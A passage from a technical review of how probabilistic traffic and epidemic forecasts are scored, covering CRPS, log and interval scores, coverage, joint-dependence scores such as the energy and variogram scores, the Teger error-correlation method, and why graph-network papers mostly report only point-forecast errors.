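It is strictly proper but, unlike the others, does not account for how close the forecast values are to the observed one. If the detector records 25 mph, a forecast gets no credit for assigning a high probability to 27 mph. Gneiting and Raftery suggest that credit for near misses is especially desirable when a distribution has several peaks.

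A log score also becomes infinite if an outcome occurs to which the model gave zero probability. One such outcome outweighs any number of good forecasts, so the score is undefined in practice for models that produce only point forecasts. The table gives the expected scores for the road.

| Forecast | MAE of the median | CRPS | 80% interval score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% risk of a jam (true) | 12.0 | 8.4 | 40 | 0.61 |
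| 5% risk of a jam | 12.0 | 10.9 | 120 | 0.93 |
| Point forecast of 60 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 120 | infinite |
| Point forecast of 48 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 168 | infinite |

Organisers sometimes cap the log score to keep it finite. Bracher and colleagues note that an American influenza forecasting challenge capped it at 10, which made it improper. In the challenge's 2016/17 season, two of 26 models had comparatively good CRPS and absolute errors but exceptionally poor log scores. Their central forecasts were fairly accurate, but their distributions gave too little probability to extreme outcomes.

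Bracher and colleagues also construct a case in which the log score and the WIS disagree. Forecast A has a mean of 60 cases, and forecast B has a mean of 80 and a smaller spread. The outcome is 190, far above both. A has the better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because its wider distribution makes 190 slightly less unlikely. B has the better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, according to their 2022 *Correction*) because its quantiles lie closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under A and 128 under B. B was therefore more useful to that hospital, though a user for whom a single surprise is ruinous may still prefer the log score.

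The log score requires a density, which a handful of quantiles doesn't determine. Analysts therefore have to assume one, including its shape beyond the outermost quantiles, where the assumption matters most. Also, if the data take only certain values, such as whole numbers, a forecaster can improve the log score by placing very narrow spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting challenge.

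### Coverage, width and the probability integral transform

Proper scores combine calibration and sharpness in one number, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which of the two needs work. Coverage and average interval width measure them separately.

Coverage alone doesn't rule out uselessly wide intervals, such as one fixed range issued all year. Average width reveals them, but even the narrowest intervals with the right coverage are not always the best. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility changes from step to step, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and an interval score of 10.64, where lower is better. Intervals from the true distribution averaged 4.00 wide but scored 9.55. The narrowest intervals had a low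 average width because they shrank to a single point whenever volatility was highest, which is when users most need a range.

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks every level at once. It is *F*(*y*), the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If a recorded speed equals the forecast's 0.12 quantile, the PIT is 0.12. For a continuous outcome and ideal forecasts, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U shape usually means that the distributions are too narrow, since too many outcomes fall in the tails. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide. If the values cluster near 0, the forecasts are too high, because outcomes keep falling in the lower part of the distribution.

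Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) turn the same check into a number, the quantile interval coverage error, in *Collaborative Deterministic-Diffusion Model for Probabilistic Urban Spatiotemporal Prediction*. They divide each forecast into equally probable ranges and average how far the share of outcomes in each range is from the expected share. They argue that papers relying on CRPS, MAE and RMSE don't systematically check whether a distribution covers the data across all its ranges.

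An ideal forecast produces a flat histogram, but flawed forecasts can produce one too. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the histograms looked flat for the ideal and climatological forecasters and for two others. The "unfocused" forecaster knew the state of the weather but blended the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. The other, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, gave each task at random to one of three students, one of whom always forecast too high, one too low and one with too much spread.

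| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

All the students' forecasts were wrong, but their faults cancelled out in the histogram. Both proper scores still ranked the ideal forecaster first.

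A model with better coverage can have a worse score. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead influenza forecasts over a season. The first model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and the second's covered 100%, so the first was closer to the 80% target. But the second had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. Their intervals were similar in width, and the difference in WIS came from the penalties for misses.

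Proper scores don't make the diagnostics redundant, though, because the CRPS reacts only mildly to a wrong spread. Suppose speeds are normal with a standard deviation of 10 mph, and three models all have the correct mean but state different standard deviations. Their expected results are:

| Stated standard deviation | MAE of the median | CRPS | 90% interval score | Log score | Coverage of 90% intervals |
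|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 8.0 | 6.1 | 62.7 | 4.53 | 59% |
| 10 mph (true) | 8.0 | 5.6 | 41.3 | 3.72 | 90% |
| 20 mph | 8.0 | 6.6 | 65.8 | 4.04 | 99.9% |

The overconfident model's 90% intervals miss 41% of outcomes. Its 90% interval score is 52% worse than the best possible, but its CRPS is only 8% worse. A badly overconfident model could therefore rank first on CRPS if its point forecasts are modestly more accurate than its competitors'. All three models also have a CRPS well below their MAE, so a probabilistic model can beat an equally accurate point-only model on CRPS without estimating uncertainty well.

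### Large sensors, rare extremes and rush hours

The CRPS is in the units of the data, so it is easy to compare with MAE, but averaging it across places gives more weight to those with large numbers. If two provinces have correct normal forecasts with standard deviations of 100 and 5 cases, their expected CRPS values are about 56 and 2.8. Halving the score in the second province would lower the average over both by little more than 2%. This matters much less for highway speeds, because most detectors record similar values.

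Bracher and colleagues defend the unequal weights by arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. A percentage error would treat the two alike. This argument is reasonable for a national planner, but less so for a researcher who wants to know whether a model works in most provinces.

Machine-learning papers often rescale the scores. The mean weighted quantile loss, as *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (2022) defines it, divides the total pinball loss by the sum of the absolute values of the data. This makes results from different datasets easier to compare, but the largest series within a dataset still dominate because the metric sums the losses before dividing. Another option is to divide by a simple baseline's score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper,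 although for yes-or-no forecasts the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduces a version of the CRPS that doesn't depend on scale. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* concludes that such a version rewards closeness to the median but doesn't penalise forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. The log score avoids the problem of units because switching from miles to kilometres per hour adds the same constant to every model's score. Reporting the CRPS for each sensor, or for groups of similar size, is a simpler remedy and keeps the score proper.

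Quantile scores can't distinguish between forecasts of rare extremes beyond the highest reported quantile. If that quantile is the 0.99, two models that report the same quantiles will get the same score, even if one expects the last 1% to mean a slightly worse week and the other expects a catastrophe. Such outcomes matter in a large network, because even perfect 98% intervals for 50 places will miss one outcome a week on average.

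It is tempting to score only the occasions when an extreme happened. On the example road, that would mean keeping only the jammed evenings, and a model that always forecasts a jam would then get a perfect CRPS of 0, while the true distribution would score 19.6. A sound alternative is to give more weight to certain values inside the CRPS:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)\right)^2dx.$$

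A traffic controller might set *w*(*x*) to 1 for speeds below 30 mph and to 0 for all others. Every evening still contributes to the score, but only through the probabilities the model gave to low speeds. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) notes that the weighted version remains proper for every choice of *w*. But it needs a full distribution or an ensemble, because a few quantiles don't provide all the probabilities it uses.

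Average coverage can hide failures at particular sensors or in rush hour. Uncertainty in city data varies by place and time. Sheng and colleagues describe fluctuations as smaller at night than by day, and larger in areas with frequent accidents. Their coverage error pools all places and times, so it can miss such failures too. Computing coverage separately for each hour, sensor and horizon can reveal them. The groups must depend on information known when the forecast was made, such as the time of day, not on what happened afterwards.

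Coverage estimates are noisy when they come from small groups of readings. With 100 independent readings per sensor, the measured coverage of perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would vary by about 3 percentage points from one sensor to another. Among 207 sensors, the worst would typically show coverage in the low eighties by chance. Readings five minutes apart are far from independent, so a few weeks of test data may contain less information about a single sensor than the number of readings suggests.

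The timing of the misses also matters. Peter Christoffersen proposed in 1998 that an interval forecast should miss with the stated frequency and that its misses should not cluster in time. A model whose 90% intervals fail for a whole evening and then hold for the next nine could pass a coverage check, but the controller would have no usable range that first evening.

### The interval-score ROC curve

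*An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to assess forecasts without choosing one interval level or averaging over all of them. It adapts the ROC curve, a graph that shows how a yes-or-no classifier trades one kind of error against another. For each interval level, the method computes the average width of the intervals over the test data and the average distance from the outcome to the nearest end of its interval, which counts as zero if the outcome lies inside. Each level gives one point on a graph, with average width on the horizontal axis and average distance on the vertical axis. The points form a curve that falls from left to right, because wider intervals miss by less.

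At the left end of the curve, the intervals have shrunk to the median, so their width is zero and the average miss distance is the MAE. A table with only point scores shows only this end.

The interval score at level α is the width plus 2/α times the miss distance, so on a plot of miss distance against width, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope −α/2. A model's best interval for a given α is the point where its curve touches the lowest such line it reaches. Milanesi and colleagues prove that the curve of the true distribution is convex and that no forecaster can get below it. If one model's curve lies below another's everywhere, that model offers better intervals for every α. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how heavily the user weighs misses against width, and a single score would not show this.

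The curve can't distinguish some distributions because it doesn't record levels. On the example road, the true distribution and the 5% model give the same two points: width 0 with a miss distance of 12, and width 40 with a miss distance of 0. They differ only in the level at which they switch from the bare median to the full range. Similarly, Milanesi and colleagues show that a normal distribution and a more sharply peaked one with the same centre have the same curve when the truth is normal.

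Milanesi and colleagues handle this by recalibrating after the comparison. For each level a user requests, they choose the model's interval with the lowest interval score on the data. A user who asked the 5% model for an 80% interval would receive its 95% interval, 20 to 60 mph, which is the correct 80% interval. The curve shows how good a model's intervals could be after recalibration, while coverage and proper scores measure the forecasts as issued. They test the method only on simulated data, so it is still unknown how often the curves of real traffic or disease models cross.

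## Theory: scoring how errors move together across places and times

Researchers usually average the CRPS or interval score over all sensors and horizons. Each term in that average depends only on the forecast for one sensor at one time, so the average can't measure how well a model predicts which errors tend to happen together.

Two hypothetical models both give the correct error distribution for each of 100 sensors, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One model treats the errors as independent, while the other gives every pair of sensors a correlation of 0.1. Whichever correlation is correct, both models have an expected CRPS of 0.564 at each sensor and the same expected MAE, coverage and interval scores.

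The models disagree about the total over all sensors. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair, so with correlation ρ it is

$$\text{Var}\left(\sum_i Y_i\right) = 100 + 100 \times 99 \times \rho.$$

The total across the 100 sensors has a standard deviation of 10 if the errors are independent and √1,090 ≈ 33 if ρ is 0.1. The model that assumes independence gives a 90% interval for the total that extends 16.4 either side of its forecast. If ρ is actually 0.1, this interval covers only 38% of outcomes. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook because one sensor's error then explains just 1% of the variance of another's, but the variance of the total includes the covariances of all 4,950 pairs of sensors.

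### Who needs totals and paths

Someone who cares about one junction at one time needs only the marginal distribution. A driver planning a trip needs the sum of the travel times on many stretches of road, where delays often coincide. Because the driver reaches each stretch later than the last, the forecast has to link different places at different times. Grid operators also hold reserves against the load of a whole region, and hospitals that can transfer patients to each other plan for their combined admissions.

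The same problem arises over time at a single sensor. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of a jam at each of the next 12 five-minute steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one jam in the hour would be 72%. If a jam always lasted the full hour, it would be 10%. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach et al., 2025) proves that such questions can't be answered from marginal distributions alone, because infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals and give different answers. It also surveys forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series, and finds that two-thirds output only point forecasts or a parametric distribution for each step.

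### Three scores for joint forecasts

Let **y** be the list of outcomes at all *d* combinations of sensor and time, and let **X** and **X′** be two independent draws from the joint forecast, such as two simulated futures for the whole network. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, is

$$\text{ES}(F,\mathbf{y}) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{y}\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}'\|,$$

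where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. With one sensor and one time step it equals the CRPS, and it is strictly proper for joint distributions.

However, the energy score reacts weakly to wrong correlations, as Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) point out in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. The formula suggests that this is because correlations affect the score only through the square root. The average *squared* distance between a simulated future and the outcome is a sum over sensors, so it depends only on the marginal distributions. Taking the square root makes a difference when the distance varies a lot from one draw to the next.

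Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs:

$$\text{VS}_p(F,\mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p - \mathbb{E}\,|X_i-X_j|^p\right)^2.$$

If traffic slows at two detectors at the same time, the difference between their speeds stays small. A model that treats the detectors as independent predicts larger differences and so scores worse. The power *p* is usually 0.5 or 1. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* that 0.5 worked best in most settings on financial data.

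The weights *w* matter in a large network such as METR-LA, whose 207 sensors form 21,321 pairs at each horizon, most of them far apart. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* that giving distant pairs less weight can make errors in the correlations easier to detect. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes a version that compares each node only with its neighbours on a graph, which would also suit road networks.

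The variogram score can't detect an error that is the same at every sensor. Adding 10 mph to every forecast doesn't change the differences between sensors, so the score stays the same.

The third option is to add up each simulated future over the sensors and compute the CRPS of the total:

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{sum}} = \text{CRPS}\left(F_{\text{sum}}, \sum_i y_i\right).$$

Here *F*<sub>sum</sub> is the forecast distribution of the total. Pic and colleagues prove that a proper score remains proper when applied to any such transformation of the forecast and the outcome. A traffic authority could therefore score forecasts of a route's travel time in the same way.

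Errors that offset each other cancel in the sum. A model that forecasts 10 mph too high at half the detectors and 10 mph too low at the other half gets the total right. Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, exploited this with daily exchange rates for eight countries. Their dummy model averaged the eight latest rates and forecast that average, plus a little noise, for every currency. Its summed CRPS was 0.0049, better than the 0.0070 of GP-Copula, the neural model they used as the state of the art. But its ordinary CRPS was far worse, at 0.4425 against GP-Copula's 0.0092.

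The table shows how the scores respond to the 100-sensor example when the true correlation is 0.1. The variogram score uses *p* = 0.5.

| Expected score | Model with correlation 0.1 | Model with independent errors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS per sensor | 0.564 | 0.564 | none |
| Energy score | 7.039 | 7.046 | 0.1% |
| Variogram score per pair | 0.1636 | 0.1642 | 0.4% |
| CRPS of the total | 18.6 | 21.9 | 17% |
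| 90% interval score of the total | 136 | 295 | 116% |

The wrong model would cause large losses for an operator who needs the total, yet its energy score is almost as good as the right model's.

### Detecting wrong correlations with limited test data

A small percentage change doesn't always mean that a score fails to detect an error. In the 100-sensor example, the log score of the joint density rises by only 3%, from 137.9 to 141.9. But the gap between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of only about 7 from one forecast to the next, so 30 independent forecasts would usually be enough to detect the wrong correlation. (The joint log score is often unavailable, because many models produce simulated futures without a density.)

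Ziel and Berk (2019) defend the energy score in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*. They repeated an earlier simulation with two normal variables. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by only 5%, compared with about 25% for the variogram score. They then tested the significance of the score differences over 512 forecasts. When the true correlation was zero, the test using the energy score clearly rejected forecast correlations of 0.4 or more and of −0.5 or less. They concluded that the energy score detects wrong dependence about as well as other scores.

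That test had two variables, hundreds of forecasts and 16,384 simulated outcomes for each. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tried harder conditions, with 30 test windows and up to thousands of variables. They made each error just large enough for the joint log score to detect it 80% of the time. When a forecast left out a correlation shared by all pairs of variables, the energy and variogram scores each detected the error only about a quarter of the time, averaged over problem sizes. Both scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of windows to match the log score.

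Marcotte and colleagues found that published comparisons of joint forecasts typically used 5 to 57 test windows. For one electricity dataset with 5,790 time points, researchers usually used seven of them. Traffic papers that report MAE use thousands of windows, though these overlap.

The same study includes a spatio-temporal test with money at stake. The manager of a network of solar plants decides a day ahead which plants to close for maintenance and how much electricity to sell each hour, and pays a fine for any shortfall. Since nobody knows the true distribution of real output, Marcotte and colleagues fitted a neural model to solar data recorded every ten minutes and treated its forecasts as the truth. They then introduced three errors and measured how often each score detected them:

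| Error | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance. The CRPS did not detect the lost correlations at all, and the variogram score did not detect the constant error, which did the most damage. This is a good reason to report both scores. In theory, the energy score covers both kinds of error, but it detected the constant error only 19% of the time.

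Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, isolated the effect of dependence differently. They took the values that three pretrained models simulated for each series and time step, and changed only which values appeared together in the same simulated future. This left every marginal forecast, and therefore the average CRPS, unchanged. They compared independent pairing with pairings based on past correlations, over 14 tasks that included weather, air quality and COVID-19 data.

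With 100 simulated futures, adding correlations between series improved the energy score by 0.02% and a variogram score for pairs of series by 4.7%. Adding correlations between time steps improved the energy score by 2.7% and a variogram score for pairs of time steps by 21.6%. Adding both kinds improved the score for pairs of series on only 11 of the 14 datasets, so past correlations don't always carry over to future errors. Many of the tasks involve different quantities, such as temperature and humidity, rather than one quantity at many places.

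Joint scores can also serve as training losses. A network that minimises the CRPS at each station gets no feedback on which values from different stations belong in the same simulated scenario. Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, trained graph networks to correct forecasts of solar irradiance at 18 stations in Chile and visibility at 30 stations in Central Europe. Training on a combination of the energy and variogram scores gave significantly better joint forecasts than training on the CRPS or the energy score alone, and better forecasts for individual stations than training on the energy score alone.

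### Teger: error correlations over a road graph

*Teger* (Moghadas, Rodrigo Bonet et al., 2026) applies these ideas to traffic. It reports that forecast errors at linked sensors on the Brussels road network stayed correlated for roughly 40 minutes. Its method, also called Teger, adds a model of these correlations to an existing forecaster, such as an STGNN.

Teger describes each sensor's error as a mixture of ten components shared across the network, plus noise of its own. The covariance of all errors over a window of 12 time steps is

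$$\Sigma = U\,(C \otimes G)\,U^\top + D.$$

The matrix *U* contains the strength of each component's effect on each sensor, and *D* contains the variances of the sensors' own noise. *C* describes how correlations fade over time, and *G* describes how the components vary together. The product *C* ⊗ *G* gives the covariance between any two components at any two time steps.

The road graph enters through *G*:

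$$G = \left(\gamma I + \beta P^\top A P\right)^{-1}.$$

Here *A* is the graph Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a pattern of errors differs between linked sensors. *P* translates between sensors and components, and the model learns it along with the constants β and γ. The inverse gives a low variance to patterns in which neighbours' errors differ greatly and a high variance to those in which they move together.

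Teger also uses the latest observed errors when it makes a forecast. If several sensors have just recorded lower speeds than forecast, it can lower the next forecasts for them and their neighbours. It widens or narrows each sensor's forecast distribution according to the size of that sensor's recent errors.

Moghadas and colleagues tested three Californian datasets with 307 to 883 sensors and one from Brussels with 195. They combined four forecasting networks with three error models: independent normal errors, an earlier method called TCVAR that models correlations over time without using the road graph, and Teger. These are the 60-minute results for MTGNN, the only graph network of the four:

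| Dataset | Summed CRPS, independent errors | TCVAR | Teger | Teger's change from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeMS03 | 0.0583 | 0.0541 | 0.0533 | −9% |
| PeMS04 | 0.0310 | 0.0275 | 0.0270 | −13% |
| PeMS07 | 0.1098 | 0.1023 | 0.1013 | −8% |
| Brussels | 0.1535 | 0.0971 | 0.0960 | −37% |

Across all four networks and four datasets, Teger lowered summed CRPS at 60 minutes by 4% to 54% compared with assuming independent errors, and by 23% on average. With MTGNN, TCVAR had already produced most of the improvement. Teger's further gain averaged 1.35%, less than the variation between training runs, and the test used only 24 windows.

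Teger's point forecasts probably changed too, because its correction for recent errors shifts the mean. Moghadas and colleagues give no table of MAE or RMSE, so the size of that change is unknown. Leaving out the correction made the summed CRPS 5% to 9% worse, depending on the dataset. Better point forecasts may therefore explain part of Teger's lead over independent errors.

A further experiment added Teger to Chronos 2, a pretrained forecasting model, without retraining it. On the Brussels data, the summed CRPS fell by 1.8% and the average CRPS per sensor by 3.7%. Correlations can't affect the average CRPS, so Teger must also have improved the forecasts for individual sensors. Rearranging Teger's simulated values to make the sensors independent, as Choi and colleagues did with other models, would show how much of the gain comes from the correlations.

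## The published record: how common point-only reporting is, and why

Moghadas and colleagues scored Teger's distributions and gave no table of MAE or RMSE. Most research on spatio-temporal graph neural networks reports MAE or RMSE and doesn't score distributions. There seems to be no exact count of these point-only papers, but reviews, benchmarks and recent papers all suggest that they are a large majority.

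### From the journals of 2008 to the papers of 2026

Gneiting made a careful count of error measures, but it is old and covers forecasting in general. He went through all 1,164 papers that twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology published in 2008, and picked out those that summarised forecasting performance as an average error. His figures add up to 208 such papers, of which 177 used squared error or a variant such as RMSE, 51 used absolute error and 17 used absolute percentage error. Some papers used more than one.

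Gneiting looked for average errors of point forecasts, so his count would leave out a paper that reported only a CRPS. It therefore can't show what share of forecasting research ignored uncertainty, but it does show how much the choice of error measure differs between communities. In the four meteorological journals, 98 of 109 papers used squared error. In business, the share of survey respondents using percentage error rose from 9% in Carbone and Armstrong (1982) to 44% in Fildes and Goodwin (2007), while the share using squared error fell from 27% to 9%. Gneiting presumes that percentages are popular in business because sales, demand and costs are never negative.

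The evidence for graph networks is less exact. Corradini and colleagues reviewed 366 papers and list MAE, mean squared error and MAPE as the most common measures for forecasting tasks, but they give no numbers. Mean squared error is the square of RMSE, so the two rank models in the same order. They also report that most of the studies make point forecasts and "relatively few" make probabilistic ones. The two probabilistic examples they cite, from 2023 and 2024, are general-purpose models, not ones for traffic, energy or disease. None of the review's fourteen research questions concerns uncertainty, and the one on metrics covers only accuracy.

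The review by Corradini and colleagues covers only papers that mention graph neural networks and time series and that appeared in highly ranked journals and conferences. It would not include a statistician's paper on forecasting dengue with a Bayesian model. Besher and colleagues list public code for more than two dozen probabilistic methods for spatio-temporal data, but such methods seem to be rare in the graph-network literature.

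Two papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, but they were hand-picked and can't show how common it is. *Nested Spatio-Temporal Time Series Forecasting* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares its model, NEST, with 11 others on three Californian traffic datasets. Its main tables contain only MAE, RMSE and MAPE, even though NEST estimates uncertainty internally. NEST groups sensors with similar histories into regions, about one for every five sensors, and predicts several quantiles of each region's future average. It passes only the median to the part of the network that forecasts individual sensors. Intervals for each sensor would have required an extra output, but Ai and colleagues could have scored the regional quantiles without changing the model.

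The second paper, *Generalizable Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Beyond the Closed-World Setting*, covers conditions in which uncertainty ought to matter most. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a model called VaryST to cope with changes after training. They trained it on traffic from 2011 and tested it on each year from 2012 to 2017. They also tested it on road networks that were not in its training data, and with up to 70% of the readings hidden. They compared it with 17 other models, again on MAE, RMSE and MAPE. If the MAE rises only a little when readings go missing, the forecasts are still close on average. A traffic controller would also want to know which forecasts had become unreliable, but a point forecast for a sensor with no recent readings looks just like any other.

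The shift to probabilistic forecasts is faster among large pretrained models, which learn from many collections of time series and then forecast new ones with little or no further training. TimesFM began as a point forecaster, and version 2.5 added an optional output for quantiles. TiRex outputs nine quantiles and Chronos-2 outputs 21. Besher and colleagues also name some models that still give only point forecasts, including Timer-XL and IBM's TTM. They found no probabilistic pretrained model that transfers from one sensor network to another.

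### What the shared benchmarks score

Benchmarks, which supply common datasets and published results to compare against, influence what authors report. Besher and colleagues list prominent forecasting resources and record whether each one evaluates predictive distributions. These are the eight that they class as benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of data | Subject | Datasets | Scores distributions |
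|---|---|---|---|---|
| LargeST | spatio-temporal | traffic | 4 | no |
| BasicTS | multivariate | several | 20 | no |
| EpiCastBench | multivariate | epidemics | 40 | no |
| LTSF | univariate and multivariate | several | 9 | no |
| SynTSBench | univariate and multivariate | several | not given | no |
| ProbTS | multivariate | several | 18 | yes |
| GIFT-Eval | univariate and multivariate | several | 23 | yes |
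| fev-bench | univariate and multivariate | several | 96 | yes |

LargeST, with up to 8,600 Californian detectors, is the only benchmark in the spatio-temporal class, and it has no score for distributions. NEST's three datasets come from LargeST. BasicTS supplies many of the baseline results that traffic researchers compare against. The three benchmarks that score distributions cover general collections of time series. The entries describe the releases that Besher and colleagues cite, so later versions may differ.

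Outside the benchmarks, the list includes two spatio-temporal resources that evaluate distributions: stengression, a model release tested on six epidemic datasets, and AIATP, a repository for predicting the paths of moving objects. Neither helps a researcher with a new traffic model, who can compute a CRPS on LargeST but has no published CRPS from the benchmark to compare it with.

### Where the format of the results table comes from

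The usual format for reporting results comes from traffic forecasting. Ai and colleagues name DCRNN and STGCN, both presented at conferences in 2018, as early models that combined a graph of sensors with a neural network for time series. Li and colleagues reported DCRNN's MAE, RMSE and MAPE at 15, 30 and 60 minutes on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, the same form that traffic papers use now. DCRNN and STGCN have since become two of the five graph-network baselines that Corradini and colleagues found most often, along with GC-LSTM, ASTGCN and MTGNN. Most of the five date from 2018 to 2020.

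A training recipe usually goes with the table. The network learns by minimising the MAE, as VaryST still does, and missing readings drop out of the calculation. If *m* is 1 where the detector recorded a speed and 0 where it didn't, the masked error is

$$\frac{\sum_{w,i,h} m_{w,i,h}\,\left|y_{w,i,h}-\hat{y}_{w,i,h}\right|}{\sum_{w,i,h} m_{w,i,h}}.$$

This recipe can also train quantile forecasts, because replacing the absolute error with the pinball loss gives a masked loss for any quantile, with the same data and mask.

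NEST shows how entrenched the reporting format is. Ai and colleagues report errors at steps 3, 6 and 12, which were 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead in DCRNN's five-minute data. NEST's data come at 15-minute intervals, so the same steps are 45, 90 and 180 minutes ahead. The paper explains its 12 input and 12 output steps as "consistent with existing literature". That is a fair reason, since it makes the results comparable, but it has little to do with how far ahead anyone needs a traffic forecast.

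Teaching material narrows the task in a similar way. In their tutorial on graph networks, Cini and colleagues first set the goal of approximating

$$p^i\left(x^i_{t+h} \mid X_{<t},\, U_{\le t+h},\, V\right).$$

This is the probability distribution of the reading at sensor *i* and future time *t* + *h*, given all past readings *X*, outside information *U* such as the time of day, and fixed features *V* such as the number of lanes. (It is a marginal distribution, so even the broad version of the task leaves out how errors at different sensors move together.) Shortly afterwards they write that "we focus on point forecasts", and the goal becomes the expected value:

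$$\hat{X}_{t:t+H} \approx \mathbb{E}_p\left[X_{t:t+H}\right].$$

The restriction keeps a long tutorial manageable, and that may be the only reason for it. The tutorial's example loss is squared error, whereas VaryST trains on absolute error, so two papers may both present point forecasts but have different targets.

### Why researchers keep to it

None of these works surveyed researchers about why they leave out uncertainty. Besher and colleagues document the limits of the software, and Gneiting lists reasons people ask for point forecasts. The other explanations (inherited tables, point-only baselines, competing versions of the CRPS and the computation required) are inferences from how researchers work.

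Of these inferred reasons, the best supported is probably that authors reuse baseline results from earlier papers. The average mobility paper in Corradini and colleagues' review compares its model with 9.4 others on 2.8 datasets, which makes about 26 baseline results. Authors can often copy these if they report MAE, but to report CRPS they have to change each baseline so that it outputs a distribution, then train and test it again. This is harder without the original code, and only 35% of the mobility papers and 3% of the energy papers link to theirs.

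Even critics of the benchmarks may follow earlier practice to keep their results comparable. Martin and colleagues took 42 results, for seven models on six traffic datasets, from the published BasicTS+ benchmark. They also found that PyTorch Geometric Temporal, a widely used software library, distributes the Hungarian chickenpox data as week-to-week changes instead of case numbers, which weakens the slow seasonal pattern that a forecaster could use. They recommend that future papers use the case numbers, but they use the weekly changes in their own main table "to connect our results to the broader literature".

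Besher and colleagues name two libraries for building spatio-temporal models, this one and Torch Spatiotemporal. They report that both are limited to point forecasts, and that developers of probabilistic methods typically release separate research code with incompatible interfaces. General time-series libraries such as GluonTS and Darts do support distributions. The gap in spatio-temporal libraries seems unlikely to be a large obstacle on its own, because the pinball loss fits on one line of code and a network that outputs nine quantiles needs little more than a wider final layer. The library may matter more for scoring, because authors are likely to publish whatever metrics the standard evaluation script prints.

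A related explanation is that the baselines have no distributions to score. This is true of DCRNN and STGCN as researchers normally run them, but it is easy to get around. Besher and colleagues built four probabilistic forecasters on the same LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences. One sets the width of its intervals from the size of the network's past errors, a method that works with any point forecaster. ARIMA, a baseline in Li and colleagues' original comparison, could also have supplied intervals. It is a classical statistical model that forecasts each series from its own past values and past errors. It treats part of every observation as random noise, and common R packages use this to calculate prediction intervals.

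It is plausible that researchers also hesitate to use the CRPS because it has several versions, but no source here documents this. Some papers average it over sensors, others compute it for the network total, and others approximate it from a few quantiles or divide it by the size of the data. Authors also average MAE over horizons in different ways, but they still use it.

Gneiting lists decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition as reasons people ask for point forecasts. A bus stop display, for example, has room for only one arrival time. But user demand can't explain which metrics papers report on METR-LA, because no one now needs a forecast of Los Angeles traffic in June 2012. A model that outputs a distribution can also provide a single number when someone needs it.

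### What a distribution costs to compute

Computing cost would be a good reason if it were high for every kind of probabilistic forecast. Besher and colleagues timed 13 models on hourly road occupancy at 963 detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each model forecast the final 24 hours once, on a single modest graphics card. These are five of the results:

| Model | How it represents uncertainty | Training (seconds) | Forecasting (seconds) |
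|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with intervals from past errors | the same interval width each time | 84 | 0.08 |
| LSTM with quantile outputs | quantiles | 170 | 0.34 |
| DeepAR | parameters of a chosen distribution | 121 | 0.20 |
| TimeGrad | simulated futures | 285 | 16.3 |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | none (5 to load) | 661 |

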